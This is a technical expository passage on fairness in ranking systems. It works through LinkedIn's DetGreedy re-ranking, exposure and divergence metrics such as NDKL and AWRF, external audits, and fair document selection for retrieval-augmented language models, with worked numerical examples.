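LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, works like the greedy method of Celis and colleagues but also enforces the minimums. If any groups would otherwise fall below their minimums at the next place, DetGreedy takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate that the caps allow. With a target of half men and half women, it gives the six job applicants the same alternating list.

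With two or three groups, DetGreedy always meets the minimums unless a group runs out of candidates. With four or more, it can fail. Suppose groups A and B have targets of 40% each and groups C and D 10% each, and the two highest scorers come from C and D. No group has a minimum in the first two places, so DetGreedy puts these two there. By the third place, A and B must each have one member, since 40% of three is 1.2, but only one place is left. LinkedIn would face this problem if it balanced gender and age together, because three gender categories and three age groups make nine combinations.

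Geyik and colleagues also offer more cautious versions. One gives each free place to the group that will need it soonest, which would have put A and B first. Another delays its choices and provably never breaks a minimum. In simulations with two to ten groups, DetGreedy had the highest NDCG of the fair methods but broke the minimums more often as the number of groups rose.

The simulations probably overstate the loss of utility at LinkedIn. They used random targets, while every group had 100 candidates with similar scores. For a list of 100 with a 90:10 target, the algorithm has to include 90 of the 100 candidates in one group, and a rough calculation gives an NDCG loss of 17%. With two groups, about one in nine simulated targets was at least this uneven. LinkedIn's real targets match the pool's gender mix, so if men and women have similar scores, a list sorted by score is already close to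 the target.

### A measure with position weights

Position weights enter only when Geyik and colleagues measure how representative a list is. Their measure, NDKL, compares the groups' shares of each prefix with the targets. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which multiplies each group's share by ln(share/target) and adds up the results. It is zero when all the shares match their targets. NDKL is a weighted average of these divergences:

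NDKL = (sum over k of v_k × divergence of the first k places)/(sum over k of v_k),

where v_k is the usual weight, 1/log2(1+k). The table shows the calculation for a list of two men followed by two women, with a target of half each.

| First k places | Men, women | Divergence | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 100%, 0% | 0.693 | 0.631 | 0.437 |
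| 3 | 67%, 33% | 0.057 | 0.500 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.431 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.159 and the weights to 2.562, so NDKL is 0.452. The order man, woman, man, woman lowers it to 0.282. No order of these four people gives a lower value, because the first prefix always contains only one group.

The order man, woman, woman, man also scores 0.282, although it divides exposure more evenly. The women get 21% less exposure than the men in this list and 29% less in the alternating one. The scores match because NDKL doesn't account for which group is ahead. After three places, it penalizes a surplus of women as much as a surplus of men, even though the surplus of women makes up for the man in first place. NDKL gives more weight to imbalance near the top, but it doesn't measure exposure.

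Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) introduced the idea of discounting prefixes in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, and *Fairness in Ranking* credits them with the first formal treatment of fairness that depends on rank. They compared a group's share of the first 10, 20, 30 and so on with its share of the whole list, and divided each difference by the logarithm of the cut-off. Their rND measure used the plain difference in shares, and rKL used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They divided each total by its highest possible value, so that scores ran from 0 to 1. Geyik and colleagues instead count every prefix, so the order within the first ten places matters, and they allow any target. The original rKL is still used, for example in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026).

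How serious an imbalance looks depends on how the difference is measured. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked criminal defendants and compared Black defendants with others. When they ranked by number of prior arrests instead of risk score, rND fell from 0.44 to 0.23, while rKL fell from 0.17 to 0.04. For small imbalances, the divergence in rKL grows roughly as the square of the difference in shares, so halving the difference removes about three quarters of the divergence.

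### The test on live users

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn ran an A/B test with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the other half saw candidates ranked by the estimated likelihood of a successful hire.

| Measure | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
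| Messages sent | – | within ±1%, p > 0.5 |
| Messages accepted | – | within ±1%, p > 0.5 |

A search counted as representative if every gender met its minimum in every prefix. DetGreedy should achieve this in every search with enough men and women, and Geyik and colleagues don't explain why the remaining 5% fell short. MinSkew@100 is the logarithm of the ratio of the worse-off group's share of the first 100 places to its target share. It has no position weights, so none of the live test's published results depend on them.

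With natural logarithms, −0.259 means that the worse-off gender typically had 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means 99%. For example, if the target was 40 women in the first 100, the sorted list had about 31, and re-ranking added nine more. But the base of the logarithm is uncertain. Geyik and colleagues define the measure with natural logarithms, but their worked example gives the logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3, which is correct only for base 10. If the test also used base 10, the worse-off gender had 55% of its target share before re-ranking.

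LinkedIn saw no significant change in messages sent or accepted and extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide. The messaging result is in one respect stronger evidence than the offline tests, which used relevance scores and assumptions about attention, because it is based on what recruiters and candidates did.

However, a lack of significant change does not show that utility stayed the same. Suppose accepted messages fell by 1% with a p-value of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 2%. The published figures don't include the intervals, so readers can't tell how large a loss the test ruled out. A loss of 0.16%, as in the alternating list of six applicants, could easily go undetected.

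The number of messages is also an indirect measure of utility. A recruiter who needs 20 candidates may message 20 people under either ranking but have to read further down the re-ranked list to find them. Candidates may accept a message because the job interests them, even if they are a poor match for it. An average over all searches can hide a larger loss in the few searches that re-ranking changed most. The test did not measure hires or how many messages went to women.

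### LinkedIn's later approach

In August 2022, LinkedIn introduced "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when their search results are not gender-balanced, as Thier reported in *Corporate America is still too male* (2022). The alerts suggest changes to the search, such as adding other relevant skills, and the recruiter decides whether to make them.

A year later, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, separated "equal AI treatment" from "product equity". By default, LinkedIn's models must satisfy predictive parity, which means that men and women with the same score have successful outcomes at the same rate. If 80 of 100 qualified candidates are men, a model can meet this standard and still show mostly men. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues list Recruiter among the products covered by predictive parity. They classify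 representative re-ranking as a product equity measure, which is a decision about the product rather than a requirement on the model. They don't say whether DetGreedy was still running.

LinkedIn's ranking models have also changed. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that reorders the top 250 results in People Search and Job Search, which are separate from Recruiter. If Recruiter adopted a similar model, the 2018 test would be weak evidence of the cost of re-ranking its results, because that cost depends on how the new scores differ between men and women.

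### An outside audit

For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues checked the rankings without LinkedIn's help. They ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and their labels agreed with manual checks in 95% of cases.

Women were under-represented in the first 25 places of nearly every job-specific search, but the imbalance had mostly disappeared by about the 75th place. The average MinSkew was well below LinkedIn's published figure. For comparison, the table adds two calculations for a large pool with equal numbers of men and women.

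| Ranking | MinSkew@25 | MinSkew@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | −0.360 | −0.213 |
| Random order, evenly split pool | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| DetGreedy, evenly split pool | −0.04 | 0 |
| LinkedIn's 2018 test, re-ranked | close to 0 | −0.011 |

Chance explains part of the audit's result, since MinSkew is the skew of the worse-off group and so tends to be negative even in a random order. Chance matters even more when one gender is a small minority. But it doesn't explain why women were usually the worse-off group. In the first 25 places, their average skew was −0.253 for general job titles and −0.144 for specific positions, compared with −0.105 when Behzad and colleagues shuffled the candidates.

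A working DetGreedy should do much better than a random order, because it also removes imbalances that arise by chance. LinkedIn may have dropped or changed the method, or the auditors may have measured something different from what LinkedIn balances. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides candidates outside the account holder's extended network, and left the hidden candidates out of their counts. Their gender labels and target shares may also differ from LinkedIn's.

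Behzad and colleagues suspect that LinkedIn still adjusts rankings by group, because the imbalance shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since the group shares in any ranking must approach those of the whole pool as more of the list is counted, and six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people.

The audit also repeated searches over five days. Women in the first 25 places on the first day were 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of them on later days. The difference was 4 points for the first 50 places and not significant for the first 75 or 100. No measure applied to a single list can reveal this kind of disadvantage.

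### Testing the same applicant twice

Another kind of audit changes a candidate's apparent group and checks whether the rank changes. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), mostly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to automate such tests. The models write neutral résumés, then add one signal of gender, age, residence, language or disability without changing the qualifications. A ranking model like those used in hiring software then ranks every version against a job description. The test includes unqualified applicants, so it can also detect signals that wrongly move someone up.

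Yashwant and colleagues give an example with five jobs, 100 base candidates and ten versions of each résumé, one of them neutral. The changes in score, the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist and the error rates for qualified and unqualified people were all within tolerance. Two other measures, the average change in rank and NDCG, gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral résumés, which contain no added signal, so it can't be evidence of bias against a group. They conclude that auditors shouldn't rely on a single score.

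Such a test can conflict with representative ranking. Among the six applicants, DetGreedy puts the third man in fifth place. If only his label changes, to "woman", the pool has two men and four women, the target for women rises to two thirds, and he moves up to second place. A counterfactual test would flag this change as bias, although DetGreedy followed its rule. Conversely, a ranker that ignores gender would pass the test even if its top results were mostly men.

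## Search and answer systems built on language models

Many search systems now use language models. Some, like LinkedIn's People Search, have a model reorder the results before a person sees them. In others, the model reads the top results and writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In RAG, a fair order matters only if it affects what the model writes, and position weights based on human attention may not apply.

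### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) measures how closely each group's share of exposure matches a target. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) uses it to score systems that find Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors to improve. Editors can't improve articles they never see, so the benchmark rewards lists that are relevant and give fair exposure to articles about different people and places.

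The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the position weights of each group's articles and divide by the total. This gives the groups' actual shares of exposure, d.
2. Set the target shares, t. The benchmark averages each group's share of the relevant articles with an outside standard, such as a region's share of world population or equality between genders, because Wikipedia's own coverage is biased.
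3. Calculate AWRF = 1 − JS(d, t).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of d and t from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1, and a perfect match has an AWRF of 1.

The benchmark's position weights are 1, 1, 0.631, 0.5 and so on, with no discount for second place. If the three men come first in the list of six job applicants, men get 66.6% of the exposure and women 33.4%. The target is half each, so the midpoint between actual and target exposure is 58.3% for men and 41.7% for women. The actual and target distributions diverge from this midpoint by 0.0210 and 0.0202. Subtracting the average of the two from 1 gives an AWRF of 0.979.

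| List of six | Women's share of exposure | AWRF |
|---|---|---|
| M W M W M W | 48% | 1.000 |
| M M M W W W | 33% | 0.979 |
| six men | 0% | 0.689 |

AWRF scores fall in a narrow range. With two groups and an even target, the score can't fall below 0.69, and the second list scores almost 0.98 even though women get half as much exposure as men.

A short list can't score well when there are many groups. The benchmark's overall score combines attributes such as gender, location and occupation into more than 11 million possible groups, and ten articles can represent only a few of them. If 60 groups deserve equal exposure and each article belongs to one group, even a list that divides its exposure equally among ten groups has an AWRF of only 0.35.

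The official score multiplies AWRF by NDCG. In 2022, five teams submitted 27 sets of rankings with 500 articles per list. Their overall AWRF ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. One of the two top-scoring sets apparently ranked articles by relevance alone, judging by its label, "RelvOnly".

### Do better rerankers rank more fairly?

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) used the same data to compare six language models that reorder search results. It classed three as reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before judging an article, although its description of one of the three, Qwen3-Reranker, mentions no such step. All six were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none was trained for fairness or given instructions that mentioned it.

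Each model reordered the top 500 results of BM25, a standard keyword search method. The original queries were lists of words such as "Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle". The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as natural phrases, in this case "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". The table shows the scores for the first ten places.

| Ranking | NDCG, keywords | AWRF, keywords | NDCG, rewritten | AWRF, rewritten |
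|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.247 | 0.338 | 0.540 | 0.336 |
| RankZephyr | 0.567 | 0.333 | 0.760 | 0.338 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.526 | 0.337 |
| MonoT5 | 0.391 | 0.338 | 0.721 | 0.343 |
| ReasonRank (reasoning) | 0.455 | 0.337 | 0.712 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-Reranker (reasoning) | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| Rank1 (reasoning) | 0.503 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.344 |

Rewriting the queries more than doubled BM25's NDCG, and most of the models raised NDCG further. AWRF hardly changed. With rewritten queries, average AWRF was 0.340 for the reasoning models and 0.339 for the others.

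Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. Their statistical tests showed that reranking changed AWRF by less than 0.05. But that margin is more than twice the difference between the highest and lowest average AWRF in the study, so the tests provide little evidence about smaller effects. The large number of combined groups also limits how much AWRF can change.

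Scores for single attributes are more informative. For these, Samuel and colleagues started from a list of mostly relevant articles. They published the attribute scores multiplied by NDCG, which favours more relevant rankings. To undo this, the attribute columns below show the published scores divided by the average NDCG. The results are approximate because the researchers multiplied the two scores for each query before averaging.

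| Ranking | NDCG | AWRF, all attributes combined | AWRF, gender | AWRF, subject's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA | 0.825 | 0.345 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Starting list | 0.886 | 0.352 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-Reranker (reasoning) | 0.923 | 0.350 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| RankZephyr | 0.972 | 0.353 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Rank1 (reasoning) | 0.996 | 0.348 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ReasonRank (reasoning) | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
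| MonoT5 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Relevance improved, but fairness on these two attributes fell and the combined score barely changed. The drop for gender is larger than it looks, because with two groups and an even target, an AWRF of 0.98 corresponds to a split of about 67:33, and 0.90 to about 84:16. Fairness may have fallen because the starting list was a fairly representative sample of the relevant articles, while the rerankers ranked particular kinds of article higher.

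ReasonRank and MonoT5 both reached an NDCG of 1. ReasonRank was fairer by gender, but MonoT5 was slightly fairer by location, so the table doesn't show a clear advantage for reasoning. Every ranking scored lowest on the subject's location. Samuel and colleagues suggest that articles often don't state the location, so a model that judges only the text can't take it into account.

### Choosing documents for a generated answer

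In RAG, the retrieval system usually passes only a few documents to the model. *Towards FairRAG* tested four ways of choosing them, using 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half about women and half about men, from 48 fields. GPT-4o mini received the beginnings of five biographies and a question such as who the most influential contributors to a field were. It could name only people from these biographies and had to cite the biography for each person.

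- The standard ranker takes the five documents most similar to the question.
- The stochastic ranker draws documents at random, favouring those with higher similarity scores.
- The forced-exposure ranker fills about half of the places from each gender, taking the highest-scoring documents first.
- The representative stochastic ranker also draws at random, but after each draw it calculates women's share of the position weight so far. If the share is below one half, women become more likely to get the next place, and if it is above, men do. When the remaining places would otherwise be too few to reach the target, it draws only women.

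Each ranker had 80 trials. The last column shows utility, which the study measured as how often the model correctly cited people from the documents.

| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced-exposure (by count) | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic (by exposure) | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

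Random draws alone didn't help, because they relied on the same similarity scores. Inserting women by count more than doubled their exposure, but put them mostly in low places. With logarithmic weights, which match the study's published figures, women who hold only the last two of five places get 28% of the exposure. In at least one trial women's share of exposure was zero, so the list contained no women and the count rule had failed.

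Tracking exposure brought women's average share close to one half, but correct citations fell by about 25 percentage points. The study didn't measure how relevant the chosen people were, and an answer can cite its documents correctly while naming minor figures, so the drop is not a utility loss in the usual sense.

The representative stochastic ranker also overshot in the generated text, where women received 63% of the citations. The study suggests that the model cites documents selectively, but a simpler explanation is that it cites most of what it receives, whatever the order. If women hold places 2, 3 and 5 of five, they have 51% of the position weight but 60% of the documents. Balancing position weight would then make the answer less balanced, because a model that cites every document would give women 60% of the citations.

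### Does document order matter to a model?

In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) replace the position discount used for human readers with a weight of 1 for each of the k documents that reach the model and 0 for all others. With these weights, capping the number of a group's documents in the first k places is the same as capping their total weight, and the order within those places does not affect fairness.

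One study tested twelve combinations of retrieval system and language model on seven tasks that draw on a user's past documents. It randomised the rankings to different degrees, aiming to give equal exposure to individual documents that improve the model's answer. On the two tasks reported in detail, nearly random rankings lowered answer quality by 0.03 to 0.20 on a scale of 0 to 1. Mild randomisation usually made no significant difference, and the few significant changes were improvements. The conditions favoured randomisation, since 31% of the available documents on one of these tasks were useful, so even a random choice often included one. The language models were also older and weaker than current ones.

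A model may not use documents equally even when they get equal exposure. Kim and Diaz checked which documents supported each answer and found that fairer retrieval generally spread this support more evenly, but the models drew on fewer documents as the rankings became more random. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, also give all retrieved documents equal weight, and separately measure how much the documents help and whether they support the answer. They found that adding retrieval widened the gaps in accuracy between queries about different groups.

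Equal weights are a simplification, but they fit the evidence on current models better than a logarithmic discount, which gives the twentieth document only 23% of the weight of the first. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Moving that document changed accuracy in English by at most 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the difference was as large as 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish.

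When order does matter, accuracy often doesn't decline steadily as the relevant passage moves down the list. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, moved a relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones and found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best when the passage was near the beginning or the end. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that this weakness in the middle occurred mainly with shorter inputs. With longer inputs, accuracy fell when the relevant document came early, the opposite of what a position discount assumes.

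Models can also seem to favor the top positions because the most relevant documents are usually there. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), models relied more on the first documents when the documents were in ranked order, but about equally on documents in every position when the order was shuffled. The models' instructions described the documents as ranked, which may also have influenced them.

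Trappolini and colleagues also tested whether position weights help predict a model's accuracy. They gave six models different sets of five passages and checked how well several measures of retrieval quality predicted which sets would lead to correct answers. The table averages their published correlations over five datasets.

| Measure | Position weights | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
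| NDCG | logarithmic | 0.54 |
| Share of relevant passages | equal | 0.58 |
| Usefulness to the model | equal | 0.64 |
| Usefulness to the model | learned from data | 0.64 |

The simple share of relevant passages did better than NDCG for every model on every dataset. Learning a separate weight for each position helped very little.

The usefulness measures did best partly because they count misleading passages as harmful. An irrelevant result that a human reader can skip may mislead a model. When one relevant passage appeared with four others, accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower if those four were highly distracting than if they were mildly distracting. The usual utility formula gives an irrelevant document a value of zero, so it can underestimate the loss when a fairness rule brings in a misleading one.

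### Fitting the weights to the model

Most of these tests had one document with the right answer, which a model can often find anywhere in the list. Order may matter more when documents support competing answers. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied this situation with questions that had two equally acceptable answers, such as a male and a female philosopher or a liberal and a conservative view. They varied which side the document at each place supported, then fitted

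output bias = w_1 × (bias of document 1) + … + w_k × (bias of document k) + the model's own bias.

Bias runs from −1, when every answer favours one side, to 1, when every answer favours the other. The position weights w_j are estimated from a model's behaviour. They differed between topics and between the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama relied most on early documents for both topics. Qwen weighted the documents fairly evenly on political questions but favoured later ones on gender. Some weights in lists of five were negative, so a document supporting one side moved the answer slightly toward the other. No single logarithmic curve fits all these patterns.

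Zhao and colleagues then chose the most relevant documents for which the formula predicted a bias of at most 0.1 in either direction. This is a position-weighted fairness constraint on the answers instead of the documents' exposure. In 17 of 24 settings, the bias they measured afterwards was within the limit.

The chosen documents scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for relevance, on a scale where 1 means the k most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 means the k least relevant. With five documents per question, Llama had chosen the woman in 17% of the gender questions. The new selection raised this to 43% with a relevance of 0.99, although the remaining bias of −0.13 was just outside the limit. Removing Qwen's political bias with three documents lowered relevance to 0.81, because the model leaned strongly to one side and the documents had to offset this.

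These scores depend only on which documents the system selects, so reordering the documents doesn't change the scores. That is reasonable if order has little effect on the quality of the answer, but the researchers didn't test this. They also report that ordinary linear programming found no solution in two settings where their own method did. This can't happen if both methods use the same constraint, because the linear program allows every selection that the other method can make.

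The fitted weights kept roughly the same pattern on a second set of political questions. The weights changed between models and topics, so a developer who replaces the language model would need to measure them again.

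## When the position weights or the relevance scores are wrong

A developer can fit position weights to a language model by running it thousands of times. Most of the studies described so far assume an attention curve for human readers, and they usually treat the relevance scores as correct. Every figure for exposure or utility loss depends on these two inputs. Errors in them can change which group a ranking appears to favour, and even whether a fairness rule reduces utility for readers.

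### One list under five attention curves

With logarithmic weights, the ranking man, woman, woman, woman, man, man divides exposure fairly evenly between men and women. The table shows how other weight curves divide exposure for the same ranking.

| How attention falls | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 1/log2(1+j) | 1.743 | 1.562 | 10% less |
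| Logarithmic, no discount for second place | 1.818 | 2.131 | 17% more |
| Each place gets half as much as the one above | 1.094 | 0.875 | 20% less |
| Each place gets 70% as much as the one above | 1.408 | 1.533 | 9% more |
| Readers view exactly three entries | 1 | 2 | twice as much |

Even switching between the two logarithmic curves changes which group is ahead, and the TREC benchmark uses the second. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, found that fairness measures also differ in the type of curve they use. In some, attention falls logarithmically. In others, it falls by a constant fraction with each position, or depends on readers stopping once they are satisfied.

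Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore propose a test that starts from the ranking and looks for an attention curve that would make it fair. If attention falls by a constant fraction from each place to the next, the list above gives men and women equal exposure when each place gets about 62% as much attention as the one before it. The auditor then asks whether real readers' attention falls at that rate. The list favours men if attention falls faster, and women if attention falls somewhat more slowly. Sapiezynski and colleagues tried the test on a résumé search engine, a dating service and Google Search, and found that the choice of curve could completely change the verdict on a ranking.

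### What is known about real readers

The logarithmic curve is a poor fit for the Google estimates, in which the first result gets about 30% of clicks and the first page gets 90%. In a list of 100, logarithmic weights give the first place 5% of the attention and the first ten places 22%. If each weight is instead 70% of the one before, the shares are 30% and 97%, much closer to the estimates.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of attention because they also depend on relevance. Sapiezynski and colleagues add that companies rarely publish click data and that eye-tracking studies are expensive. An attention curve measured on one site may also be wrong for another, since someone looking for a fact may read two or three results, while a recruiter may read dozens of résumés. For very short lists, Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest equal weights, on the assumption that people read everything.

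Page layout also affects which positions get attention. Many shops and streaming services show items in a grid, where readers may skip whole rows. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) scored the same book recommendations under several assumptions about layout and browsing. Adjusting for the grid changed the AWRF scores but left the recommenders in the same order. Switching between a constant-fraction curve and one that assumes readers stop once satisfied did change the order, so which system looks fairest can depend on the assumed curve.

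### A policy that is fair under any weights

Policies like the coin toss that puts men either at positions 1, 4 and 6 or at positions 2, 3 and 5 avoid this problem, because each group holds every position half the time. Each group's average exposure is therefore half of the total position weight, whatever the weights are.

For two groups of equal size, the only policies that are fair under every falling curve are those in which each group holds every place half the time. If all readers view only the first place, equal exposure requires each group to hold it half the time. If they view exactly two places, each group must also hold the second place half the time, and the same reasoning applies to each lower place. When the groups differ in size, each must hold every place in proportion to its share of the items.

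The utility loss still depends on the weights. With the original scores of 0.80 down to 0.75, the coin toss lowers utility by 0.43% under logarithmic weights, by 1.1% if attention halves at each position, and by 1.9% if readers see only the top position.

For these applicants, the coin toss is also the most useful policy with equal exposure under logarithmic weights, so fairness under all the other curves doesn't lower utility any further. For other applicants, it can. Suppose three men have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 and three women all have 0.50. Equal exposure under logarithmic weights lowers utility by 1.9%, but giving each group half of every place lowers it by 4.2%, because the highest-scoring man can no longer be ranked first most of the time. The policy that loses 1.9% is fair only if the weights are right. It ranks a man first at least 75% of the time, but if readers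 view exactly four entries, women get three times as much exposure as men.

### Exposure to the wrong readers

Even correct position weights would measure only attention, while the people being ranked want clicks, income or a job. In Saito and Joachims's example with two users and two items, giving items exposure in proportion to merit left item 2 worse off than a random order would have. The rule counted exposure to either user equally, although item 2 was more relevant to one than to the other.

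As a remedy, Saito and Joachims choose the ranking policy that maximises the product of the items' expected clicks. This product, known as Nash social welfare, is zero if any item has no expected clicks. In the example, it is highest when each user sees a different item.

| Policy | Item 1's clicks | Item 2's clicks | Product | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
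| Merit-proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 5.4% |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 23% |
| Largest product | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 7.7% |

Both items now do better than in a random order, and neither would gain by taking over the other's positions. Under merit-proportional exposure, such a swap would have raised item 2's clicks from 0.28 to 0.42. Maximizing the product loses more utility than is needed to meet these two standards. Showing item 2 to the second user 87.5% of the time would just meet both, with a loss of 6.7%.

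Saito and Joachims prove that the largest product always meets both standards when only the top place counts. For longer lists, the guarantee is approximate and requires every item to have several near-equivalents. They also offer a version that gives more weight to items with higher total relevance. A moderate setting loses 7.0% in the example and still meets both standards. A stronger setting loses 4.5%, but item 2 gets 0.23 clicks, fewer than under merit-proportional exposure.

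In simulations with 100 users and 50 items, some items were far more popular than others. When popularity was most uneven, sorting by relevance left 80% of the items with at least 10% fewer clicks than a random order would have given them. Merit-proportional exposure did this to 40% of the items, and maximizing the product did it to none. Compared with merit-proportional exposure, the moderate version reduced the items' potential gains from swapping by over 40% and lowered utility by at most about 4%. These click counts come from assumed position weights, so the method corrects for who sees an item but not for errors in those weights.

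The value of exposure can also change over time. Li and colleagues compared their method of balancing income with six existing fairness methods, adapted to use income instead of exposure. On one dataset with regular ups and downs in income, four of the six distributed income less fairly than plain sorting by relevance did. Across four tests, the new method was 1% to 11% less unfair than the best of the others. Because every method used income, the comparison doesn't show how unfair incomes would become if a site balanced exposure alone.

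### A hiring experiment

LinkedIn's live test counted messages and did not report who got hired. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 people on a crowdwork site to act as employers. Each saw three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with everyday jobs, and chose four from each in order of preference. The jobs were moving assistance, event staffing and shopping.

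Every list had seven men and three women, and TaskRabbit's order put most of the women near the bottom. Some participants saw this order, while others saw the same people in random order or in the order produced by LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm. DetGreedy, with a target of 42% women, put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. This lowers utility by at most 0.7%, measured with TaskRabbit's scores and logarithmic position weights.

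The table averages the published selection rates over the three jobs. The figures for exposure assume logarithmic weights.

| Women's profiles compared with men's | Women's exposure | Women among first choices | Women among all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less experience | 23% → 31% | 5% → 14% | 18% → 22% |
| Similar | 20% → 31% | 5% → 14% | 18% → 24% |
| As good or better | 21% → 31% | 36% → 56% | 46% → 47% |

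Re-ranking raised women's exposure by 46% on average. Their share of first choices rose by 81%, but their share of all four choices rose by only 15%. The benefit of a higher place therefore depended on how many people an employer wanted. In the paper's regression, which adjusts for gender, experience and ratings, the odds of being the first choice fell by about 22% with each step down the list, while the odds of being among the four fell by about 8%, so no single attention curve would fit both.

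When women's profiles were as good as the men's or better, employers already chose women for nearly half of the places, so re-ranking could change little. Some participants wrote that they deliberately balanced men and women. For jobs helping people move, employers were still less likely to choose women than men with similar profiles. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking has less effect where employers have a persistent preference for one gender.

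The experiment has limits as a test of attention. All ten candidates fitted on one screen, and participants read in the instructions that an algorithm had ranked the candidates using full résumés that participants couldn't see. Participants may therefore have treated a high place as evidence of quality, and that effect could weaken if employers knew a gender target had influenced the order. Participants also had little at stake, since they didn't have to work with the people they chose.

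### Scores that underrate one group

So far, utility loss has meant loss as measured by the relevance scores. If the scores systematically underrate one group, a fairness rule can lower the measured utility of a list while raising its true utility.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study a simple model of such bias. The measured score of a person in the disadvantaged group is

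measured relevance = β × true relevance,

where β is between 0 and 1. Everyone else's score is correct. In the general version, someone who belongs to several disadvantaged groups has their score multiplied by the factor for each.

Suppose three men have true relevance 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and three women have 0.78, 0.68 and 0.58. The best order alternates between men and women. If the women's scores are multiplied by β = 0.7, they are measured as 0.546, 0.476 and 0.406, so sorting puts all the men first. Requiring at least half of each prefix, rounded down, to be women restores the alternating order.

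| Ranking | Utility by measured scores | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 2.106 | 2.347 |
| M W M W M W | 2.076 | 2.374 |
| Effect of the rule | −1.4% | +1.1% |

Measured with the site's own scores, the rule would appear to cause a loss of 1.4%, although readers gain 1.1%. The rule also works without an estimate of β, because multiplying all the women's scores by the same number doesn't change the order of the women, and the rule determines how to combine the two groups.

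Making exposure proportional to the biased scores would give the women 32% less exposure than the men, instead of the 3% less they would get based on their true relevance.

Celis and colleagues prove that for any set of true scores, some set of minimums for each prefix leads to the best true ranking, however strong the bias is. But finding these minimums requires knowing how many members of each group the best ranking has in each prefix. If true relevance has the same distribution in both groups, the expected number is proportional to group size, so a proportional minimum is a natural choice. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, they prove that this minimum recovers nearly all of the true utility in long lists. With logarithmic weights, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of places. The theorem gives no constants, so it doesn't bound the loss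 for a list of any particular length.

They tested the idea on scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, which 384,977 people took. In one simulation, they treated the exam scores as true relevance and ranked 100 of 1,000 candidates after multiplying the women's scores by a half or a quarter. Requiring a minimum share of women in the ranking, up to their share of the candidates, raised true utility, and the best minimum brought it close to the maximum. When the women's scores were not reduced, the minimums made little difference unless they were very strict.

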